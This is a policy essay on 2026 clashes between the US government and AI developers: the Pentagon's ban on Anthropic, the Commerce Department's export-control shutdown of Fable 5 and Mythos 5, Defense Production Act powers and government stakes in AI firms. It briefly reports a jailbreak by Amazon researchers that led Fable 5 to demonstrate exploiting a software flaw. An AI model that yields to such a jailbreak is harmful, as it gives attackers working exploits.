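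OpenAI's published terms look similar to Anthropic's, with one more exclusion than Anthropic insisted on. OpenAI's contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which quotes principles the company issued in July. OpenAI also says companies should help inform decisions about military use, "not make them alone".

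If these limits bind the Pentagon as the summary suggests, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much of what it had called intolerable from Anthropic, which makes Lin's finding of retaliation look stronger. But the contracts may instead let the Pentagon decide what counts as surveillance or as directing a weapon, in which case OpenAI's limits would restrain the military much less than Anthropic's would have. A summary written by one party isn't enough to determine which is true. Either way, OpenAI has reason to worry about the D.C. Circuit's ruling because, like Anthropic, it trains its models to refuse requests and puts limits in its contracts. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

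The Pentagon has used the change of suppliers to get models closer to what it wants. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September it was moving its classified work to frontier models adapted for the military. The 180 days had run out at the beginning of September, but on 11 September the Pentagon still had classified work on Claude, which it had officially considered a significant risk for six months.

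### The government keeps buying

In dealings that the Pentagon's ban did not cover, the government soon went back to Anthropic for its hacking model, Mythos. Anthropic briefed several agencies on the model before announcing it on 7 April. Trump had told all agencies to stop using the company's products five weeks earlier, but Lin had suspended his order by the time of the announcement. On 17 April, Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. According to press reports in the court record, NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) started using Mythos at about that time.

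The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so one part of the department was reportedly adopting an Anthropic model while the rest was removing Anthropic's products. Lin concluded that no one who truly feared sabotage would behave this way. This conduct is easier to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, because the court was concerned about a model refusing an order in combat. A refusal matters less when an analyst is hunting for bugs and can try another tool.

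In December Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available on Amazon's cloud service for the US government. The unwire.hk article *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that public-sector cybersecurity teams can use it if they pass Anthropic's vetting. In this case, the supplier is choosing which government customers to accept. Some participants in an earlier trial reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws between April and July, although Anthropic has not disclosed how many were serious. Booz Allen, a large government contractor, said one of its analysts had used Mythos to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team months.

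Anthropic can be selective because few rivals offer anything comparable. The 17 former officials cite the Pentagon's own interest in Mythos as a sign of what the country loses by excluding the company.

### Elected officials and unwilling suppliers

The government's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a secretary of war, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* describes the only outside brief filed for the government in the D.C. Circuit. The brief argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology is a danger in wartime even if it means no harm. The court took a similar view in its closing passage, which RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reproduces. The court reasoned that a model that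 shuts down might wreck an operation, and that an unconstrained model might pick the wrong targets. Judge Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

Amodei acknowledged that the Pentagon, not Anthropic, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. His objection to autonomous weapons rested largely on doubts about Claude's reliability, which Anthropic is well placed to judge. That objection should weaken as models improve. The objection to surveillance rested on a view about what the law should forbid, which a company has no special claim to decide. Congress has the best claim, and it could end this part of the dispute by writing rules on AI surveillance. OpenAI says it would support legislation on the riskiest military uses.

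The two principles are usually compatible. Officials can decide how the military fights, and a company can decline to supply something, as long as the military can buy it elsewhere. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to replace Anthropic. Excluding Claude from contractors' military work is also defensible, since a weapon that depends on Claude can fail just as badly whether a contractor or the Pentagon built the model into it. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic went much further, because it would have punished a refusal to sell by destroying unrelated business.

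The compromise depends on the military having other suppliers. If all three leading developers refused the same use, the military would have to accept weaker models, build its own or compel one of them. The Pentagon did not face that choice, because OpenAI was ready to sign.

### What the exclusion cost Anthropic

Anthropic's direct loss was small. The whole $200 million contract was worth a little more than one day of its sales in the third quarter of 2026. The D.C. Circuit said the company's reported valuation had passed $900 billion since the exclusion. When its shares began trading in November, investors valued it at more than $1.5 trillion.

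This growth doesn't show that the ban was harmless. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban. Anthropic probably also lost sales that no court document records. Lin also suspended the broadest measures on 26 March, less than four weeks after Hegseth announced them. Anthropic prospered under the narrower exclusion that remained, and nobody knows how it would have done if Amazon had been forced to choose between Anthropic and the military.

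Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to supply a model for the military's classified systems, and it lost its say over how the military uses AI on them. But the Pentagon never got Anthropic to drop its two limits. Few suppliers could have held out as Anthropic did. A start-up that earned most of its income from military contracts would have faced bankruptcy within months, and after the D.C. Circuit's ruling it would have less chance of relief in court.

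## Export controls and the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Pentagon's ban applied only to the military and its contractors, and government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted the company's main product, ordering it to keep two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from foreigners. Within hours nobody, including Americans, could use them.

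### Eighteen days offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that use its models to find and fix security holes. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report published by teiss, cites a person close to the company who said US officials had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release.

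At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lutnick told the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied worldwide and covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its older ones running.

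Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that the exemption included the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

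### Amazon's warning

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one of them.

David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser, described this as a serious failure that could make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), an early legal analysis by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, sets out both sides' versions. Anthropic says the flaws were minor and already known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company gave the same task to eight other models, one of them Chinese, and that all eight could produce the same demonstration.

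Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but most of the other evidence supports it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter that called the threat overstated. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Still, on 12 June officials could not be sure that the jailbreak would expose only minor flaws, and Anthropic had spent months warning people about what the underlying model could do. Asking for a short pause while both sides checked would have been reasonable, but a worldwide order with 90 minutes' notice is much harder to justify.

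Amazon was an unlikely source for the complaint because it had a great deal to lose by damaging Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon has invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, and its stake accounted for more than half of a recent record quarterly profit. Some commentators suspected a commercial motive, since Amazon develops its own models, but some reports suggest that it took the finding to Anthropic first.

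The Wall Street Journal reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had raised the matter with the White House. When a House committee asked about this in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, would neither confirm nor deny it. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risk and pointed to CAISI as the body that does such work. That explanation is hard to reconcile with CAISI's praise for the safeguards, if Anthropic described it accurately.

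### How a letter became a ban

BIS normally controls a product by adding it to a public list, often after inviting comments. It can also skip that process by sending one company a confidential "is informed" letter, which immediately requires the company to have a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), but the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world.

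Lutnick cited two legal authorities. The first, section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick named that risk in the letter, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The second, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

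The order also depended on the "deemed export" rule, which allowed it to cover people inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in its office, the law can treat this as an export to Canada. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign under the rule, but people on temporary work visas do.

Even if a model counts as controlled technology, it is hard to see how a risk of Chinese or Russian spying justifies requiring a licence for every Canadian. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick about this and other issues in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice steps that the 2018 law requires for new controls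 on emerging technology. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no review across government departments but maintained that an "is informed" letter did not need one.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce could have been trying to control, which are the model's weights, its answers, and access to it.

The weights fit export control law best, because anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. But the weights stay on the servers when a customer uses Fable 5, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that those employees might include people the company needed to fix the problem.

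Some answers could also count as "technology," which the regulations define as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Controlled items include certain hacking tools, so on that theory Commerce could restrict answers that help someone build one, but it would have no reason to restrict help with a tax return. Lutnick's letter named the two models but did not specify any type of answer. It also did not identify any controlled item that the models were needed for, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes.

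Commerce therefore had to treat access itself as an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that this stretches the definition of an export considerably. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal how the technology works. Someone using Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer but does not see the weights or the code. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software remotely was not an export, as long as no technology or source code was transferred.

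The essay supports its argument by comparing a model's answers to object code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer translates it into object code, which the machine runs and people can barely follow. Giving source code to a foreigner in the United States can be a deemed export, but the regulations exempt object code, even though an engineer can work out part of the source from it. The essay argues that if the chance of reverse engineering doesn't make object code a release, the chance of learning something about a model from its answers shouldn't make the answers one either.

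Commerce's best reply is distillation, in which a rival puts an enormous number of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers, gaining some of the first model's abilities without seeing its weights. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek do this. The comparison with object code may understate the problem, because distillation can transfer general skills rather than the workings of a single program. But distillation takes a very large number of queries, so it would justify limits on very heavy users or on users in particular countries. It doesn't explain why a Canadian programmer could not ask a single question, and it has little to do with the jailbreak that prompted the order.

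In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use of controlled technology. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had pushed for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the authority and not just to remove doubt about a power it already had. The bill has not become law, but in November BIS claimed power over remote use of advanced chips under the existing statute, so it seems to be extending the theory behind the June letter.

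Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, though he wrote before the letter was public. On the published text, the Harvard essay is more convincing about ordinary users. Commerce has a much stronger case about access inside the company, because foreign researchers who work directly with the weights do receive the technology. The leading developers employ many such researchers. A licence requirement limited to those employees would be easier to defend in court, and it would give the government a say over internal use and research, which none of its voluntary tests provides.

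A court could have settled some of this. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, and argued that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later. No ruling, settlement or withdrawal has been publicly reported since then. Judges usually dismiss a challenge to an order that no longer exists, although they can continue if the government might easily do the same thing again. Anthropic was better placed to sue than any customer but chose to negotiate.

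### What Anthropic agreed to

Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials in the days before the first relaxation, according to Fortune (2026). Lutnick addressed his final letter to Brown rather than to Dario Amodei, whom administration officials had often attacked. In it, he listed Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity.

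Anthropic published a more detailed list:

- When a future model significantly advances abilities that matter to national security, chosen government partners get early access to test both the model and its safeguards before broad release.
- Anthropic tells officials about serious jailbreaks and shares the fixes so that they can test them.
- It assigns staff and "a significant compute allocation" to joint research and government testing.
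- It helps to write a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic was already doing some of this. It had worked with government testers for nearly two years, and Fable 5 had gone through such tests. The important change is that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. Ten days before the first letter, Trump had signed an order that kept pre-release testing voluntary, but for Anthropic it is now a condition of selling its best models. The company still formally decides when to release a model, but if it went ahead over officials' objections, it could expect them to reimpose the licence requirement.

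The government also influenced the safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests, and reports that it blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon found. It also blocks more harmless programming requests, which an older model then answers, so customers had to accept a slightly worse product to regain access.

By September, Anthropic's relations with the Commerce Department had recovered, though the Pentagon still treated the company as a supply chain risk. "We trust Anthropic," Lutnick said in an interview quoted in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), adding that the company had "done what we asked".

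Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms in February, when the contract at stake was a small part of its business. In June it conceded most of what Commerce asked for within three weeks. The June demands were easier to accept, because Amodei already favoured government testing and Commerce did not ask the company to drop its limits on surveillance or weapons. But Anthropic was also preparing a stock market listing, and could hardly leave its newest product switched off while it waited for a court ruling.

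### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Security researcher Peter Girnus pointed out that the government's earlier attempts to restrict software through export controls, such as the limits on encryption in the 1990s, had generally failed (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, US law classed strong encryption software as a munition, and the government wanted to keep it from foreigners so that American intelligence could keep reading their messages. Companies could easily export only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values (2⁴⁰), few enough for a computer to try them all. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a version with weaker encryption outside the US. In 1995, a French researcher broke a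 message encrypted with that version in eight days.

The controls failed partly because software is easy to copy. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon circulated abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. Supporters printed PGP's source code in books, which the controls did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

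Foreign companies meanwhile sold strong encryption too, so the export controls took business from American firms without keeping the technology from anyone. Online shopping also needed encryption to secure payments. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the licensing rules for encryption source code violated the right to free speech. The court agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Companies could now sell ordinary encryption products to most of the world after a single technical review.

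Fable 5 is much easier to control than PGP was. Nobody outside Anthropic has a copy, so the company could withdraw it worldwide in an evening. Open-weight models lack this advantage because people can copy them as freely as they copied PGP. Foreign competition is a problem for controls on both PGP and Fable 5. If Anthropic's tests were right and a Chinese model could already produce the demonstration that alarmed officials, the suspension did little to keep that ability from China. The free-speech argument is less certain to apply to AI models, because the 1999 ruling was about code that people write and read, and a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads.

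The encryption controls largely failed, but they did keep strong encryption out of many foreign products for most of a decade. When they ended, as in the settlement of June 2026, the government gave up a broad licence requirement and kept a technical review. Reaching that point took years with encryption and 18 days with Fable 5.

### Reactions abroad

Foreign customers learned that an American official could cut them off without warning or accusation. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes uncertainty among allies whose cyber defences had suffered from the loss of the models. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Three days after the launch, the order cut off the institute's British staff along with all other foreigners.

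The first relaxation distinguished more explicitly between Americans and allies. It restored American organisations' access to Mythos 5, but on 30 June Anthropic was still discussing access for its international partners with the government. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, mocked a policy that would allow advanced chip sales to China while denying Britain the best American models.

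In India, the suspension strengthened calls for "sovereign AI", meaning systems that a country controls itself, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ban sparks lawsuit against US Commerce Department* (2026). A country that wants this can't quickly train a rival to Fable 5, but it can run an open-weight model on its own computers, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The order, which was meant to keep an American model from Chinese spies, may therefore have won Chinese developers some customers. The suspension was short and demand for Anthropic's models kept growing, so the effect on its sales was probably small. Governments choosing systems for hospitals or power grids have more reason to take the suspension into account.

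Business customers can protect themselves more cheaply. Spencer Fane advises them to add terms to their contracts that cover sudden government shutdowns and to have a second supplier ready. The next suspension would then disrupt customers less, but the developer would lose more revenue because those customers would switch to a rival within hours.

### Whether Commerce could do it again

Little in the law would prevent another letter. The settlement includes no criteria for bringing the controls back and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A developer would have to show that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and its models would probably be offline during the case.

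Kessler told the House committee in July that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate with the voluntary process. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that similar restrictions could return. The threat may be more useful to the government than another suspension, because it requires no action and applies to every developer. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request on the same day that Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5.

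Using the power again would be damaging. The June order took a defensive tool away from American companies and alarmed investors, and officials had to undo it within three weeks. It did so much damage because Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans. If developers start to verify their users' nationality, a natural precaution after June, the next order would be easier to issue because Commerce could cut off foreigners without affecting American voters and businesses.

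Congress could replace the letters with a proper procedure. In July, Democrat Ted Lieu, who had signed the questions to Lutnick, and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in response to the Hugging Face break-in, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Export law is poorly suited to such an accident because the OpenAI model involved had no customers and the danger did not depend on anyone's nationality.

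## Emergency powers, shareholdings and nationalization

The Commerce Department could take Fable 5 off sale, but export law gave it no power to make Anthropic build or supply anything. The Defense Production Act gives the government some of that power. Congress passed it in 1950, early in the Korean War. Presidents have since used it to ration aluminium and copper, to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic and, in 2023, to collect information about AI.

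### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The mildest power in the Act is a right to demand information. The president can require anyone to provide information that is "necessary or appropriate" to administering the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). President Biden used this power in his 2023 order, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs, safety-test results and protection of their weights. President Trump revoked the order, but a president could use the power again without going to Congress. The president could also ask about models that a company keeps for its own use, which the voluntary testing of 2026 mostly does not cover. Anyone who refuses to answer risks up to a year in prison, but the maximum fine is $10,000. Anthropic took in about that much every five seconds in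 the third quarter of 2026.

Under the Defense Production Act, the government can also give a contract a priority rating, which requires the supplier to fill that order before any other. An AI developer with such a contract would have to serve the Pentagon ahead of its other customers, and a cloud company might have to hand over computing capacity it had promised to someone else. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls this power the Act's workhorse. The government regularly uses it for defence purchases, including software.

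Broader powers in the same part of the Act let the president make a company accept a contract it doesn't want, and allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks national defence requires. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so nobody knows how broadly courts would let a president use it.

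### The threat against Anthropic

Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February 2026, during the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Courthouse News' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* reported that some experts called such a use of the Act unprecedented. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the idea by the end of that week in favour of designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, so no court has ruled on it.

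The legal answer depends on what Hegseth would have demanded, which might have been the same Claude without the restrictions in the contract. Under the Act's regulations, a company can normally reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were part of the service and that it didn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. The government would have replied that the weights and abilities were identical and only the terms differed. Rozenshtein thinks neither argument is decisive, but that the sweeping language on allocation slightly favours the government.

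A demand to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain military tasks would be much harder to defend. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the Act doesn't clearly allow the government to order one. The government could point to the Act's definition of "services", which includes developing critical technology. But the Supreme Court has grown reluctant to find vast powers in vague wording, and it had recently struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs partly for that reason.

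The nearest precedent comes from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, ruling that Congress had chosen not to grant such authority. The FBI relied on a general law about court orders, so a government using the Defense Production Act would start from a stronger position. But it would face a free-speech objection that Apple's case left unresolved. If choosing a model's values is a form of expression, forced retraining would make a developer express values it rejects.

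The demand with the strongest legal support would therefore have gained the Pentagon the least. In the essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier developer, imagines the government obtaining Claude on its own terms, only for the model to refuse to help select targets. Changing that would require retraining, which the Act may not cover.

Hegseth might not have needed to win in court, since a believable threat can make a company give in. Rozenshtein expected a company served with an order to comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and ask a judge to suspend it within days. But Anthropic refused despite the threat.

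The Act may soon lapse. It was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap spending law extended it in early September, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). That law funds the government only until 11 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), and the Act's extension probably ends the same day. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new priority-rated contracts, though they may still be able to place orders under existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *defense production act lapse effects on rated contracts and orders*.

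Congress will probably renew the Act, as it has at least 53 times. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act by five years but allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Presidents declare national emergencies readily, so this limit would restrain them less than it appears to.

### Shares that carry no vote

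The Act also lets the president offer money. In October 2026 Trump used this power to support oil production and refining, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. The Pentagon had already used the Act more broadly in July 2025, when it agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare earths producer. The Act allows purchases and subsidies but doesn't mention buying shares.

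The federal government had stakes in 41 companies by December 2026, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The government also bought stakes in hundreds of banks during the 2008 financial crisis, but Congress had passed a law for that purpose. Cato analyst Tad DeHaven calls the current holdings "completely improvised".

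Intel is the largest holding and the model that Trump usually mentions. In August 2025 the government agreed to put in $8.9 billion, which it already owed the company in grants and other support, in return for 9.9% of the shares. The stake is passive, with no board seat and no rights to govern the company or receive inside information, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. By April 2026 it was worth $36 billion. Trump showed more power over Intel before the deal than the shares gave him afterwards. He called for the chief executive to resign, and within days the chief executive agreed to give the government the stake.

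Trump raised a similar idea for AI developers on 5 June 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, quotes him on making the public "a partnership in this revolution". Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that neither man had a legal mechanism.

According to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*, reports emerged in July that Sam Altman had discussed offering the government 5% of OpenAI. He suggested that other leading developers put similar stakes into a public fund. A source told Reuters that month that Anthropic had held no such talks, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported on 1 October that when TIME asked Trump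 about stakes in both companies, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake is worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for every American. If OpenAI gave the shares away, its other owners would bear that cost. If the government paid full price, taxpayers would gain only if the shares went up. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was reportedly seeking in its next funding round, the stake would be worth $70 billion.

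The stake might give the government a say over only the sixth of the six decisions, who receives the profits. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors, so under the present rules a 5% shareholder couldn't choose one. Even the half Sanders proposed, worth $426 billion, would give the government half the profits but no right to appoint the board, unless the law that created the stake also changed OpenAI's governance. Ordinary shares would give the government little more control over the other leading developers, because founders hold the decisive votes at Anthropic and at Google's parent, Alphabet.

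When asked in September whether the government should own part of the AI companies, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said, "I hope not," and added that government should not "get in the middle", according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. He also opposed stronger regulation and preferred to enforce existing law. But by October he was promising to use export controls and other executive powers on developers that did not cooperate, The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports. Unlike a passive stake, those powers would directly affect developers' releases and customers.

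The House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would limit the government's use of the Act to buy shares in companies. The government could not end up owning 15% or more of a company, and would have to sell its shares as soon as commercially feasible. It would also have to report that the company could not raise private investment on reasonable terms. OpenAI and Anthropic can raise very large sums, so neither would qualify today. But the limits would apply only to purchases under this Act, and the government funded its Intel stake with money from other programmes.

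### A veto in a single share

By contrast, a golden share gives a government control but has almost no financial value. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025 for about $14.9 billion, it needed the US government's approval, which Trump gave in return for one special share. The share lets the president block certain decisions, including moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, shifting production abroad and closing some plants early. The government used this leverage in September 2025, when US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its works in Granite City, Illinois. The company reversed the decision after officials objected.

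A golden share in an AI developer could carry a veto over, for example, releasing a model that had failed a government test or moving its weights abroad. The veto could also cover the developer's internal use of a model, which few of the government's current tools reach. The holder would need a right to information, because it could not veto a training run it didn't know about. A veto could block a developer's plans, but it could not make the developer train the model that the Pentagon wanted.

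A golden share would be harder to obtain than to design. The government could block Nippon Steel's merger, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable approval pending. A developer might accept a golden share in return for loan guarantees, federal land for data centres or the end of an export restriction. The Commerce Department already has similar power over Anthropic, since Lutnick can restore the licence requirement if the company breaks its June commitments. A golden share would specify in writing which decisions that power covers, which would arguably protect the company better than an open-ended threat.

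### The White House and Nvidia's chief executive

Choosing who runs a company is usually the most important right its owners have. In November 2026 the White House influenced that choice at Nvidia without owning any of the company.

Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November after acknowledging an affair with a Chinese technology executive whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang later told Congress that he did not believe she was an intelligence asset and that he had not shared confidential company information with her. About a week after resigning he offered to return, and the board said it did not intend to reinstate him.

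The White House then intervened. Vice President JD Vance spent the weekend pressing Trump's case with the board, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in Times Leader's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Officials assured the directors that Huang's return posed no national security risk, and the board voted unanimously to reinstate him on Monday 23 November, according to Yeni Safak's *Trump seriously considering US stake in Nvidia, report says*. Trump told CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do."

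Trump had an interest in exaggerating his part, and the board had other reasons to change its mind. Staff and investors had signed a petition for Huang, and the shares rose more than 31% on the day he returned. But the board had turned Huang down only days earlier. The government could vouch for him while federal investigations of the affair and of suspected chip smuggling continued, which removed an obstacle that investors couldn't. Nvidia also needs federal licences to sell advanced chips to China. A board in that position would find it hard to ignore any request from the president.

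A day later Trump told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late" for the government to take a stake in Nvidia. White House officials told Semafor that he was serious, although he hadn't raised the idea with the company. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* points out that the Intel method wouldn't work, because Nvidia has no comparable federal grants to convert into shares. A tenth of Nvidia's roughly 24 billion shares, at about $165 each, would have cost around $400 billion on the day Huang returned. Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that the company doesn't need government aid.

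Trump personally owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, according to his financial disclosures. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently and denies any conflict of interest. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have promised to investigate Huang's case and will probably look into the government's shareholdings too.

### What a full takeover would require

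The US Constitution allows the government to take over a company but sets two main conditions. The president needs legal authority, normally from a statute, and the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for private property taken for public use.

The Supreme Court enforced the first condition in 1952. During the Korean War, President Truman faced a national steel strike and ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and within two months the Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had acted without authority. Five years earlier, Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents a general power to seize plants in labour disputes. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion, which later courts have relied on heavily, that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

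The Defense Production Act then included a power to requisition property, but Truman's lawyers considered the procedure too slow. Congress let that part of the Act expire in 1953. A provision of the 1948 Selective Service Act, still in force, allows the president to take possession of a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces. Congress wrote it for factories making "articles or materials". The government could try to apply it to a data centre, but it would have to argue that a model's answers are articles, and the provision gives no clear right to a company's research or its commercial business. A lasting takeover of a developer would almost certainly need a new law.

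Congress has come no closer to nationalizing AI than mentioning the option in proposed legislation. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Among other tasks, the programme would draw up options for Congress in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise, and these could include nationalization. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft national AI law that incorporates the bill, including its reference to "potential nationalization".

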